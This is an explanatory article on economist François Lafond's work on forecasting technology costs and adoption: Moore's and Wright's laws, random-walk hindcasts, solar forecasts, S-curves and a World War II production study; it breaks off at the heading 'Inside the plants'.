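# François Lafond's research on technological change and forecasting at INET Oxford

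## Lafond's position at INET Oxford and the two laws of falling cost

François Lafond is an economist at the University of Oxford who studies technological change and how well people can forecast it. He is Deputy Director of the complexity economics programme at the Oxford Martin School's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford). Much of his research starts from the observation that many products, from transistors to solar panels, get cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. If the rate holds, future costs are partly predictable. It is harder to determine whether a government can speed up the decline by buying more of the product.

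Lafond received his doctorate in 2014 from UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht that specialises in the economics of innovation. According to INET Oxford's undated notice of his promotion to Deputy Director, he started there in February 2014 and had worked there for six years, which dates the promotion to about 2020. He helps lead the group with its director, J. Doyne Farmer, a professor of complex systems science and his most frequent co-author. *François Lafond*, his entry in the economics bibliographic database RePEc, splits his affiliation equally between INET Oxford and the university's Smith School for Enterprise and the Environment. He is also on the external faculty of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr François Lafond*.

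Complexity economics treats the economy as many different people and firms that keep adapting to one another, and tries to explain large patterns, such as financial crises, by their interaction. Many conventional models instead use one typical household or firm to represent all the others and assume that markets settle into balance. *Introduction* (Mealy, Bednar and colleagues, 2026), a chapter that Lafond co-wrote, traces the field to a ten-day workshop in 1987 at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where ten economists met ten natural scientists. The economist W. Brian Arthur named the field in 1999, according to *A Brief History of the Emergence of Complexity Economics* (Beinhocker, Farmer and colleagues, 2026).

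The Oxford group brings together economists, mathematicians, physicists, geographers and computer scientists. The methods INET Oxford names as typical are network analysis and agent-based simulation, in which a computer follows many separate households or firms as they react to each other. Lafond's cost forecasts instead use fairly ordinary time-series statistics. They are tied to complexity economics by the search for one pattern across very different cases. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assume that every technology follows the same random process, with only the average rate of change and the size of the shocks differing between technologies.

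Lafond wrote nearly all of this work with others, and the order of names gives a rough idea of who led each paper. He is the first of seven authors on the main test of Wright's law as a forecasting tool, and the first author of the study of World War II production, which he wrote with Diana Greenwald and Farmer. Farmer is listed first on the paper about Moore's law, but its two authors are in alphabetical order, so this is weak evidence that he led it. Anton Pichler is the lead author of the model of how patenting in one field depends on patenting in others, and R. Maria del Rio-Chanona is the lead author of the model of automation and job changes. Lafond is a co-author of both. He has also co-written papers on the slowdown in productivity growth, supply networks between firms and the economics of COVID-19. The few papers that RePEc lists under his name alone are some early ones on patents,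 citations and the organisation of knowledge, from 2012 to 2015, and a recent survey of technological forecasting.

### From expert judgement to cost curves

Technology forecasting is more than a century old but became a structured discipline only after World War II, according to the US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, and *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces, surveyed what the war had produced and what might follow.

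Much of the forecasting since then has relied on expert judgement. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed that list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and advised forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, especially where falling costs make further innovation cheaper. *Technological Forecasting*, a 1980 overview, had already counted trend extrapolation among the "old standbys".

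Farmer and Lafond criticize expert opinion on two grounds. Experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer; forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. It is also very hard to work out in advance how accurate an expert will be, whereas anyone can test a statistical rule on old data and measure its errors. Farmer and Lafond still want planners to use both expert opinion and statistical rules.

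Lafond's survey, *Forecasting technological progress* (2025), covers this history and then brings together a decade of INET work on time-series models for performance curves, which plot how a technology's cost or performance changes. It appeared as a working paper in March 2025 and in February 2026 as a chapter of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV*, a two-volume collection he helped edit. When the Santa Fe Institute's press launched the book, he said that in the field's newer style of work, researchers let models run "and then check against reality" (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI Press launches "The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV"*, 2026).

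The chapter closes with a research agenda, and the unfinished studies in its bibliography suggest where the work is heading. One is on forecasting the cost of renewable energy country by country, and another is on whether new technologies now spread faster than they used to. A third, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, came out in August 2026. It forecasts adoption along S-curves, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The study developed within the group, since Lafond and Farmer were also two of the three supervisors of Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis.

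So the agenda covers both what a technology costs and how quickly people adopt it. The Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, which Farmer leads and for which Lafond is the contact, also has this wider scope. INET Oxford lists the programme's two subjects as the energy transition and artificial intelligence, and plans a public data resource with the website Our World in Data.

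### Moore's law and Wright's law

Both laws concern unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. Researchers often have to use prices instead, because firms rarely publish their production costs. Unit cost is also a crude measure because it ignores changes in the product itself. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that a transistor in a modern chip is different from a transistor sold singly decades ago.

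Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised version of Moore's law is about cost, and it applies to any technology. Unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate specific to that technology:

$$c_t = c_0\, e^{\mu t}$$

Here $c_0$ is the initial cost, $c_t$ is the cost after $t$ years, and $\mu$ is the annual rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. With $\mu = -0.105$, the cost drops 10% a year. Something that costs 100 dollars now will cost 90 next year and 81 the year after, and will fall to 50 in six to seven years.

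The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The rate of change varies widely between technologies, and not all technologies get cheaper. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive over the decades that Farmer and Lafond plot.

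In the formula for Moore's law, cost falls with time regardless of how much is produced. Economists call this kind of decline an exogenous trend.

Wright's law puts production where Moore's law has time. Theodore Wright published the idea in 1936 in a study of aircraft manufacture. The quantity that matters is experience, or cumulative production: everything made so far. If $q_i$ is the output of year $i$, then experience in year $t$ is

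$$x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} q_i$$

The sum should begin with the first unit ever made, but data usually begin later, so researchers have to estimate the earlier output. This estimate can greatly change how fast experience appears to grow. If a product's output is a steady 100 units a year and the records start with the first unit, experience doubles in the second year, from 100 to 200. If makers had already produced 900 units before the records start, experience grows by only 10% in the second recorded year, from 1,000 to 1,100.

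Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time experience doubles:

$$c_t = B\, x_t^{\,\omega}$$

$B$ is a constant, and $\omega$ is the experience exponent, the percentage change in cost associated with a 1% rise in experience. If $\omega = -0.33$, doubling experience multiplies cost by $2^{-0.33} = 0.80$, a fall of 20%. A product that starts at 100 dollars then costs 80 dollars after one doubling and 64 after two. But each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so if sales are flat, the cost falls more and more slowly.

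Rocket launches come close to this example. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching space, reports that launch cost per kilogram fell 0.34% for each 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent up, or about 21% per doubling. The study also distinguishes learning curves from experience curves, which many writers treat as the same thing. A learning curve, in the narrow sense, describes a single technology whose makers standardise and scale up. An experience curve covers a whole product category, so it also includes new processes, market changes and jumps between rocket generations.

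### A near tie, and the reason for it

Nagy and colleagues tested which of two seemingly rival theories, Moore's law and Wright's law, forecasts better. Their result is the starting point for most of Lafond's work on costs. The four authors included Farmer but not Lafond.

They gathered yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in series covering 10 to 39 years. They then tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to a past date, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what had happened. The six were the two laws, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule that ties cost to annual output to reflect economies of scale, and two mixtures.

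Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law just behind. The rule based on annual output did worse at short horizons. A mixture of the two laws, proposed earlier by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well. But its forecasts were so erratic, a standard symptom of fitting noise, that the team dropped it from the final comparison. Under the team's error model, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Errors varied roughly ten times more between technologies than between laws, so the choice of law matters much less to a planner than whether the product is easy to forecast, as beer is, or volatile.

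The engineer Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 how such a tie could come about. If experience itself grows exponentially, at a rate $r$, then $x_t = A\,e^{rt}$. Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$c_t = B A^{\omega}\, e^{\omega r t}$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = \omega r$. Say experience grows by 35% a year, so that $r$ is about 0.30, and the exponent is $-0.33$. Then $\mu$ is about $-0.10$, and cost falls between 9% and 10% a year. Someone who looked only at the cost series could not tell whether time or production was behind the fall. Nagy and colleagues found that experience did grow roughly exponentially in almost every one of their technologies, and that the exponents they measured lay close to the values that Sahal's formula implies.

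The team tested whatever data it could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and output. A technology that failed early leaves no such record, so the result holds for products that lasted. Farmer and Lafond object to the test's statistics. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to the whole history and forecast from that line, so their solar forecast drops sharply in its first year because the latest price was above the trend. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest observed cost, and report better accuracy on average, especially at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues had considered that option but judged that their own method gave more stable errors.

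In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used a different method, forecasting the costs of 51 products from their latest cost, and also found that the two laws perform about equally well. In an earlier test, Stephan Alberth (2008) had found Wright's law vastly better than a time trend. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law can gain a large advantage only where experience grows very unevenly, and in their data it mostly grows smoothly.

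The two laws forecast about equally well but have different implications for policy. A subsidy for solar panels would lower prices for all later customers if production drives the fall in cost, but if cost falls with time alone, the subsidy would pay for panels that would have become cheaper anyway. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is just as good for a business-as-usual forecast, and more convenient because it doesn't require a forecast of production. Wright's law can guide policy only if experience causes cost to fall, which their paper does not try to establish. The causation could run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. They also cite evidence of large improvements in technologies that had hardly gone into production.

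Hindcasting can show a planner how far wrong a rule has been at five or twenty years, and so how wide a range to put around the next forecast. But it cannot separate the effects of time and experience while both rise together, however many technologies the data cover. Separating them requires a case in which output jumped for reasons unrelated to cost, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American production in World War II. Patent records and job histories help answer different questions, namely which technologies build on which others and where workers can go when machines take over their tasks.

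## Forecasts tested against past data: costs and adoption

Farmer and Lafond make distributional cost forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. They use hindcasting to check whether those probabilities are right.

### A random walk instead of a trend line

On a logarithmic scale, a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year follows a straight line. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost, the usual approach is to fit

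$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the amount by which the cost in year $t$ misses the line. These misses do not carry over. If a shortage pushes the price of solar modules 30% above the line this year, the best forecast for next year is still a price on the line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year's cost starts from last year's, moves by an average step $\mu$ (the drift), and receives a random shock $n_t$. The typical size of the shocks, their standard deviation $K$, is the technology's volatility. In this model, the 30% stays in the price unless later shocks happen to cancel it, so uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. By contrast, with a trend line whose slope is known exactly, a forecast for twenty years ahead would be as accurate as one for next year.

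To make a forecast, they take the latest cost and extend it at the average rate of the past $m$ yearly changes. The error after $\tau$ years has two sources. There will be $\tau$ new shocks, each with variance $K^2$, and if they are independent their variances add up to $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. As an average of $m$ noisy changes, it has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year. After $\tau$ years the mistake is $\tau$ times as large, so its variance is $\tau^2$ times as large. Together:

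$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

A misjudged trend and new shocks contribute equally to forecast error when the horizon $\tau$ equals $m$, the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With only five yearly changes to learn from, the misjudged trend contributes more at any horizon beyond five years.

Shocks in neighbouring years of the data tend to be in the same direction. One cause may be that many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk produces this kind of correlation. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next. When both the data record and the forecast horizon are long, this multiplies the variance of the forecast errors by about $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$, which is 1.9 for $\theta = 0.63$.

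### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity. They went through each series year by year, estimating drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes and forecasting costs for every later year on record. Five changes are very few, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than twenty years ahead.

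An error of 20% is small for computer memory but very large for milk, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should fall on one bell-shaped curve, whatever the product and however distant the forecast. They nearly did, but only with a fairly high $\theta$. Without autocorrelation, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The average of the $\theta$ values estimated for each technology, 0.25, was also too low to account for the errors, but a value of 0.63 fitted well.

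That value fits partly because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the same value matched the errors at twenty horizons, and they point out that no value might have done so. They also found that longer windows gave smaller errors, up to the sixteen years they could test properly. This is expected if each technology's drift is fairly stable, and it supports using a long record where one exists. At horizons beyond eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to show this.

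The count of 8,212 also overstates the evidence. The number of possible forecasts grows with roughly the square of a series' length, so American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of them, a third of the total. Farmer and Lafond reran the analysis with equal weight for each technology and got much the same result. Forecasts from neighbouring years also overlap and tend to fail together, so they judged the fit against thousands of simulated data sets with the same overlaps.

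### Solar modules in 2030

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of $-0.10$ and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt. Seventeen years of drift multiply it by $e^{-1.7}$, or 0.18, so the median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents.

Farmer and Lafond give a chance of about 5% that the price would still be at least 82 cents in 2030. For that to happen, the logarithm of the price would have to end up 1.7 above the median. Without autocorrelation, the error variance is $0.15^2 \times (17 + 17^2/33) = 0.58$, so the standard deviation is 0.76. The required gap is then 2.2 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1%. With $\theta = 0.63$, the standard deviation rises to 1.03 and the chance to the reported 5%, and the 95% range for the price runs from about 2 cents to 1.13 dollars.

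When Lafond and colleagues returned to solar modules two years later, they used a $\theta$ of 0.23 for Moore's law, which would put the chance that costs do not fall at about 3%. The median forecast is the same in all three cases, but a planner concerned about bad outcomes has to rely on $\theta$, the parameter that is estimated least precisely from the data.

The method can also compare technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. They estimated that solar had an even chance of undercutting it by about 2024.

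### Why production figures add so little

Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 products drawn from the same 53 technologies. For Wright's law, they related each year's change in cost to that year's growth in experience. They also gave it an advantage by supplying the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

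Sahal had shown that when experience grows at a steady rate $r$, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of $\omega r$. Lafond and colleagues show that the forecast errors become identical too. Under Wright's law, the error variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{(\text{total future growth of experience})^2}{\text{sum of squared past yearly growth}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the volatility that experience leaves unexplained. With steady growth, the fraction is $(\tau r)^2/(m r^2)$, which is $\tau^2/m$ again. Uneven growth would help Wright's law, because the record would then show how cost responds to production.

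Experience is the running total of output, so one bad year barely changes it once it has built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues calculate how much smoother this makes the growth of experience than the growth of output. If output grows at an average rate $g$, the variance of experience growth is about $\tanh(g/2)$ times the variance of output growth. For $g = 0.10$ that is 5%, so the standard deviation of experience growth is less than a quarter of that of output growth. In their data on beer, the standard deviation was 9.1 percentage points for yearly output growth and 1.6 for experience growth.

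For solar modules, the experience exponent is $-0.380$ and experience grew at a rate of 0.318 a year. Their product, $-0.121$, equals the drift in the modules' cost series. Volatility is 0.145 under Wright's law and 0.153 under Moore's law, so the two laws give nearly the same forecasts. For milk, the exponent of $-2.59$ would mean an improvement of 83% per doubling of experience, but milk output grows by less than 1% a year, so a doubling takes most of a century. The exponent is large mainly because it is a modest rate of improvement divided by a tiny rate of growth.

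### Models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six energy technologies for which past expert forecasts existed and generated model forecasts from various earlier years using Moore's and Wright's laws. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is hard to justify given their worse record.

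Nearly all the model and expert forecasts were too pessimistic about progress. Farmer and Lafond had found the opposite at long horizons in their wider sample, so it would be unwise to correct future forecasts in either direction. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the paper's authors, made a similar point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, noting that the study covers one period and a set of energy technologies whose costs are correlated. Because the six technologies got cheaper together in the same decade, they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would.

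The models also need a cost history, which new technologies lack. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way around this, in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs tailoring, and researchers translate the ratings into likely experience exponents. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. But even a good estimate of the exponent may not be enough. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially depending on whether experience in one region or design is assumed to lower costs in the others.

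### From cost to adoption

In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the use of solar energy. It had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and at that pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this projection as a point of comparison, without an error range, and it is almost certainly far too high. Solar supplied 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024, according to Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). That is 2–3% of the useful energy the world consumes, and growth has slowed to roughly 30% a year.

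An exponential trend in adoption has to bend at some point, because markets fill up. Wagenvoort and colleagues therefore fit S-curves, using 120 mature technologies from canals to mobile phones. They chose the Bertalanffy-Richards process, a growth equation that biologists also use. Wagenvoort sets out the method in a chapter that is an earlier version of the joint paper. If $Y$ is the level of adoption and $L$ the level at which it will saturate, the growth rate is

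$$r = k\left(1 - \left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $k$ is the initial growth rate. With $\beta = 1$ this is the familiar logistic curve, on which growth has dropped to half its initial rate when the market is half full. The best overall choice for the 120 technologies was $\beta = 2/3$, and with that value growth has already dropped to 37% of its initial rate at the halfway point. After rescaling each technology for its speed, size and timing, a single curve of this shape accounts for 93% of the variation.

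This is a good description in hindsight, when $L$ is known. Early on, $Y/L$ is close to zero and the data contain little information about $L$. Wagenvoort therefore uses Bayesian inference, which starts from the range of growth rates and volatilities seen in other technologies and updates it with the technology's own record. In backtests that started when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level, the median error was less than a factor of two, in some cases over horizons of up to a century. The forecast ranges were too narrow at first, especially at the upper end, so he and his co-authors widened them by an amount fitted to the same 120 technologies.

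An older study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, gives some reason for caution about a universal curve. It covers about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and reports that adoption does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively people use a technology as well as how many have it. This suggests that the shape depends on what one measures, though it does not contradict a Bertalanffy-Richards curve for world totals.

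### What a range of 18 to 290 can support

Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast is that solar will supply 85 PWh a year in 2050, about as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 PWh. They conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the NGFS, a network of central banks, are too pessimistic about solar.

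The interval supports this for the typical scenario. The median of 1,837 scenarios from the IPCC's last assessment is 7.7 PWh in 2050, according to Wagenvoort, well below the bottom of the interval. The case against the most aggressive scenarios is weaker. The IEA's net-zero pathway has 24.2 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050, which would produce about 21 PWh at 2024's output per watt. The forecast suggests that this is low, but it is still inside the interval.

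There is also some reason to doubt the median. The interval in the thesis was 13 to 470 PWh, so the upper limit fell by more than a third between two versions in the same year. Even the new limit is more than three times the world's present useful energy. The forecast uses only past adoption and ignores demand, storage and competing technologies. If such factors make the highest outcomes impossible, excluding those outcomes would lower the median.

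The bottom of the range is more reliable, but it depends on the assumption that growth slows along a smooth curve. Solar is still growing almost exponentially, so if it follows a Bertalanffy-Richards curve, it must be far from saturation. Wagenvoort estimates that it has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its final level. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues dispute that kind of inference in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, published in April 2026. They find that in many countries the growth of solar and wind power accelerates at first and then continues at a roughly steady pace, with pulses that often follow policy changes. They argue that a curve fitted to the early years cannot show when the acceleration will stop.

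Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 artificial worlds of 150 countries each, trained a machine-learning model to predict global growth from incomplete national records, and then applied it to the real records. Their central projection is that solar will supply 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, with the middle half of outcomes between 15% and 29%. The world generated 31 PWh of electricity in 2024. Even if that doubles by 2050, 21% would be only 13 PWh, and 29% would be 18 PWh, the bottom of the range that Wagenvoort and colleagues give. Jakhmola and colleagues' hindcast from 2015 came close to the actual shares in 2023, but it covered only eight years, and neither group can test a forecast of solar to 2050.

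The disagreement should narrow well before then. Jakhmola and colleagues expect solar to provide about 12% of electricity in 2030, twice its share in 2024. If solar output instead keeps growing by 30% a year, it will pass 9 PWh in 2030, equal to nearly 30% of all electricity generated in 2024.

Some months before the solar forecast came out, Tankwa (2026), a colleague at INET Oxford, argued in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causal mechanisms or universal laws. He criticises people for treating total stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. The distinction matters here because one forecast is for energy supplied and the other for a share of electricity. He also warns that careless use of the curves turns a contested political process into a story of inevitability. Wagenvoort and colleagues come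 close to this when they write that the world will likely meet ambitious climate targets faster than most people believe.

### Records of success

All these backtests share the bias towards lasting products that limits the test by Nagy and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and many of their chemical series come from the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book *Perspectives on Experience*. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published experience curves and warn of a "strong sample bias". Products whose costs did not fall may have been left out of these sources because they were poor examples of an experience curve.

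Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement adds to the problem, because identifying them required the whole record. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1970s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of their sample and found little change, but both halves came from the same favourable selection of technologies.

The solar cost forecast takes its drift and volatility from solar's own history and only $\theta$ from other technologies, so the bias does not carry over to it directly. But people tend to ask for forecasts of technologies that have recently done well. Some of that success will have been luck, and a drift estimated from a lucky period is too steep. Five years of data give very little protection against this error, though thirty-three years give some.

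For adoption, Wagenvoort started with 1,362 series and kept 120, all of them at 80% or more of their estimated final level. Only 68 had enough early data for a forecast from the 5% mark. He acknowledges a bias towards successful technologies, and he and his co-authors got similar results from a less strictly filtered set of 154. But the additional series came from the same collection, which is unlikely to include a technology that vanished after a few hundred sales. This bias matters more for a technology that has barely reached the market than for solar, which already provides about 6% of the world's electricity, because the 120 series can't be used to estimate how often new technologies get no further.

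## World War II production as a test of whether output lowers cost

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American production in World War II to estimate how much of a fall in cost comes from experience and how much from an exogenous trend.

### Why an experience curve can mislead

An experience curve may partly reflect lower prices increasing sales. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to how much firms have produced, such as better machine tools from another industry, and omitting these from a regression distorts the estimated effect of experience. The simplest remedy is to add a time trend, but in peacetime experience usually grows too steadily for a regression to separate its effect from that of the trend.

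Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned about these problems in energy and climate models that rely on experience curves. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in the working-paper version of their study, present his argument in a simple form. Unit cost depends on experience and time, and demand depends on price and time:

$$c_t = B\,x_t^{\,\omega}e^{at} \qquad\qquad q_t = D\,c_t^{-\epsilon}e^{dt}$$

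Here $\omega$ is the true experience exponent, $a$ is the exogenous trend in cost, and $d$ is the growth of demand for reasons other than price. The elasticity $\epsilon$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and price equals unit cost. If output grows at a steady rate, experience grows at the same rate. A naive regression of cost on experience alone then gives the exponent

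$$\frac{\text{growth of cost}}{\text{growth of experience}} = \frac{a+\omega d}{d-\epsilon a}$$

Suppose the true exponent is $-0.2$, the exogenous trend lowers cost by 3% a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 0.5. Cost then falls by 5.6% a year while experience grows by 12.8%, so the naive exponent is $-0.43$, more than double the true one. A planner who relied on it would expect each doubling of experience to cut cost by 26%, but the doubling itself cuts cost by only 13%. If experience had no effect on cost, the naive exponent would still be $-0.26$.

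Lafond and colleagues needed output that grew unevenly as well as demand that did not respond to cost. With an elasticity of zero, the naive exponent in this example is $-0.50$, because the regression omits the exogenous trend. Adding the trend doesn't help if experience grows at a constant rate. In the original example, an exponent of $-0.2$ with a 3% trend fits the data perfectly, but so does an exponent of $-0.43$ with no trend, or a 5.6% trend with no effect of experience.

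### Weapons bought for the battlefield

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and what the forces ordered depended mainly on the fighting. Price was among the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the March 1942 criteria were only speed of delivery and two rules about making good use of existing plants and machinery. A War Department review board noted in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

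Orders later levelled off and then fell, which broke the usual link between experience and time. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. Output later recovered somewhat but never returned to its peak. The hours of labour per car kept falling more or less throughout, so high monthly output can't explain the fall in hours. On logarithmic scales, hours per car plotted against the total number built follow a roughly straight line, as Wright's law implies.

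Ford had built 3,773 of these cars by June 1945. Experience, measured as cumulative output, multiplied in the first few months, but by the end an average month added only about 4% to the total. If experience lowers cost, cost should have fallen more slowly as experience grew more slowly, whereas under a pure time trend it would have kept falling at the same rate.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets to look for this pattern more widely:

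- 152 monthly series on hours of labour per unit, made up of 124 combinations of aircraft and plant, five types of ship and 23 products from Ford's archives.
- 523 products from across the munitions programme, with monthly output and two unit costs each, one early and one late. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
- Ten monthly indices of contract prices, for the War Department as a whole and its branches.

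Their preferred regression explains each month's change in cost by that month's growth in experience:

$$\Delta\log c_t = a + \omega\,\Delta\log x_t + \text{noise}$$

The constant $a$ is the expected change in cost in a month when experience does not grow. For the 523 products, Lafond and his coauthors used the change between the two dates and the number of months between them. Adding monthly output to the regressions made almost no difference once experience and time were included.

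| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of experience | Experience exponent | Exogenous trend, per month | Exogenous share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours (152 series) | 6.6% | 20.1% | −0.217 | −2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 0.8% | 7.4% | −0.055 | −0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | −0.106 | −0.4% | 54% |

All the rates are changes in logarithms, so they can be added. For labour hours, experience contributes $0.217 \times 20.1\% = 4.4\%$ a month and the trend another 2.2%, so the trend accounts for a third of the 6.6% total. The trend's share for the 523 products is higher than the monthly rates suggest because Lafond and colleagues calculated it from the total change over each product's interval, which gives more weight to long intervals.

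These figures come from the working paper. The journal article's online appendix (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) repeats the main ones for labour hours, and the article describes the two effects as important "in roughly similar proportions".

### How firm the split is

Wartime conditions were better than peacetime ones for separating the effect of experience from that of time, but they were far from ideal. The correlation between experience and time was 59% for the 523 products, 81% for labour hours and 86% for contract prices. The article's abstract describes these correlations as weak, which understates them, although comparable figures for the chemical industry are all above 90%.

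The labour data give the most precise estimates, but the trend's share of the fall in hours, a third, still depends on the method. When Lafond and colleagues relate the level of hours to the level of experience, instead of using monthly changes, the trend shrinks to 0.4% a month, or about 6% of the fall. When they use the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, it grows to 3.6% a month, or about 55%. When they let experience fade over time, the version that fits best has 32% of it surviving a year, and the trend's share is 46%. The exponent on experience stays negative in all these versions, so the evidence that experience mattered is stronger than the evidence for how much it mattered.

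Hours per unit are also a poor stand-in for cost, since a plant with new machines needs fewer hours but has to pay for the machines. Hours fell more than seven times as fast as either measure of total cost, partly because aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, make up most of the labour series. The exogenous trend in hours is about 23% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress, so it probably includes the effect of wartime investment. Military orders prompted much of that investment, so demand may have caused part of the "exogenous" fall too. A third would then overstate the part that would have happened anyway.

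The contract-price result is fragile. The trend of 0.4% a month has a standard error of 0.3%, and the experience exponent narrowly misses statistical significance. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own trend, the exponent goes from $-0.106$ to $0.004$, so the effect of experience disappears. The same change hardly affects the result for labour hours. They also excluded the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices, and this tilts the sample towards goods that got cheaper. The contract prices and the 523 unit costs come from largely overlapping raw data, so the similar shares of 60% and 54% are not independent evidence.

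Both of these datasets also depend on guesses about production before the war. American firms built 62,401 aircraft before the war and 296,429 during it, a ratio of 0.21. Lafond and colleagues therefore assumed that earlier production of each aircraft model equalled 21% of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were built, this adds about 140 fictitious earlier aircraft. For labour hours, they assumed no earlier experience.

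Halving or doubling the guesses for contract prices would not change the conclusion much. But if all the guesses were twenty times too high, the trend would explain the entire fall. Lafond and colleagues consider such large errors implausible and estimate that the trend explains at most about 70% of the fall.

Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers. For example, Boeing settled the design of its B-17 bomber after the first 134 of 6,981 planes, and later changes were small. This makes it easier to measure how output affects cost, because a plane from 1944 is comparable with one from 1943. But solar panels get cheaper partly through new designs, and the wartime data contain little evidence on whether buying more of today's design speeds up development of the next one.

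Lafond and colleagues left research spending out of their regressions because they found no monthly figures by product. Research spending grew quickly during the war, as did experience, so if the research lowered costs, the estimates for both experience and the trend are too large. They argue that military research often aimed at better weapons, which can cost more per unit. This is plausible for aircraft engines or radar, but they could not test it.

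### Inside the plants

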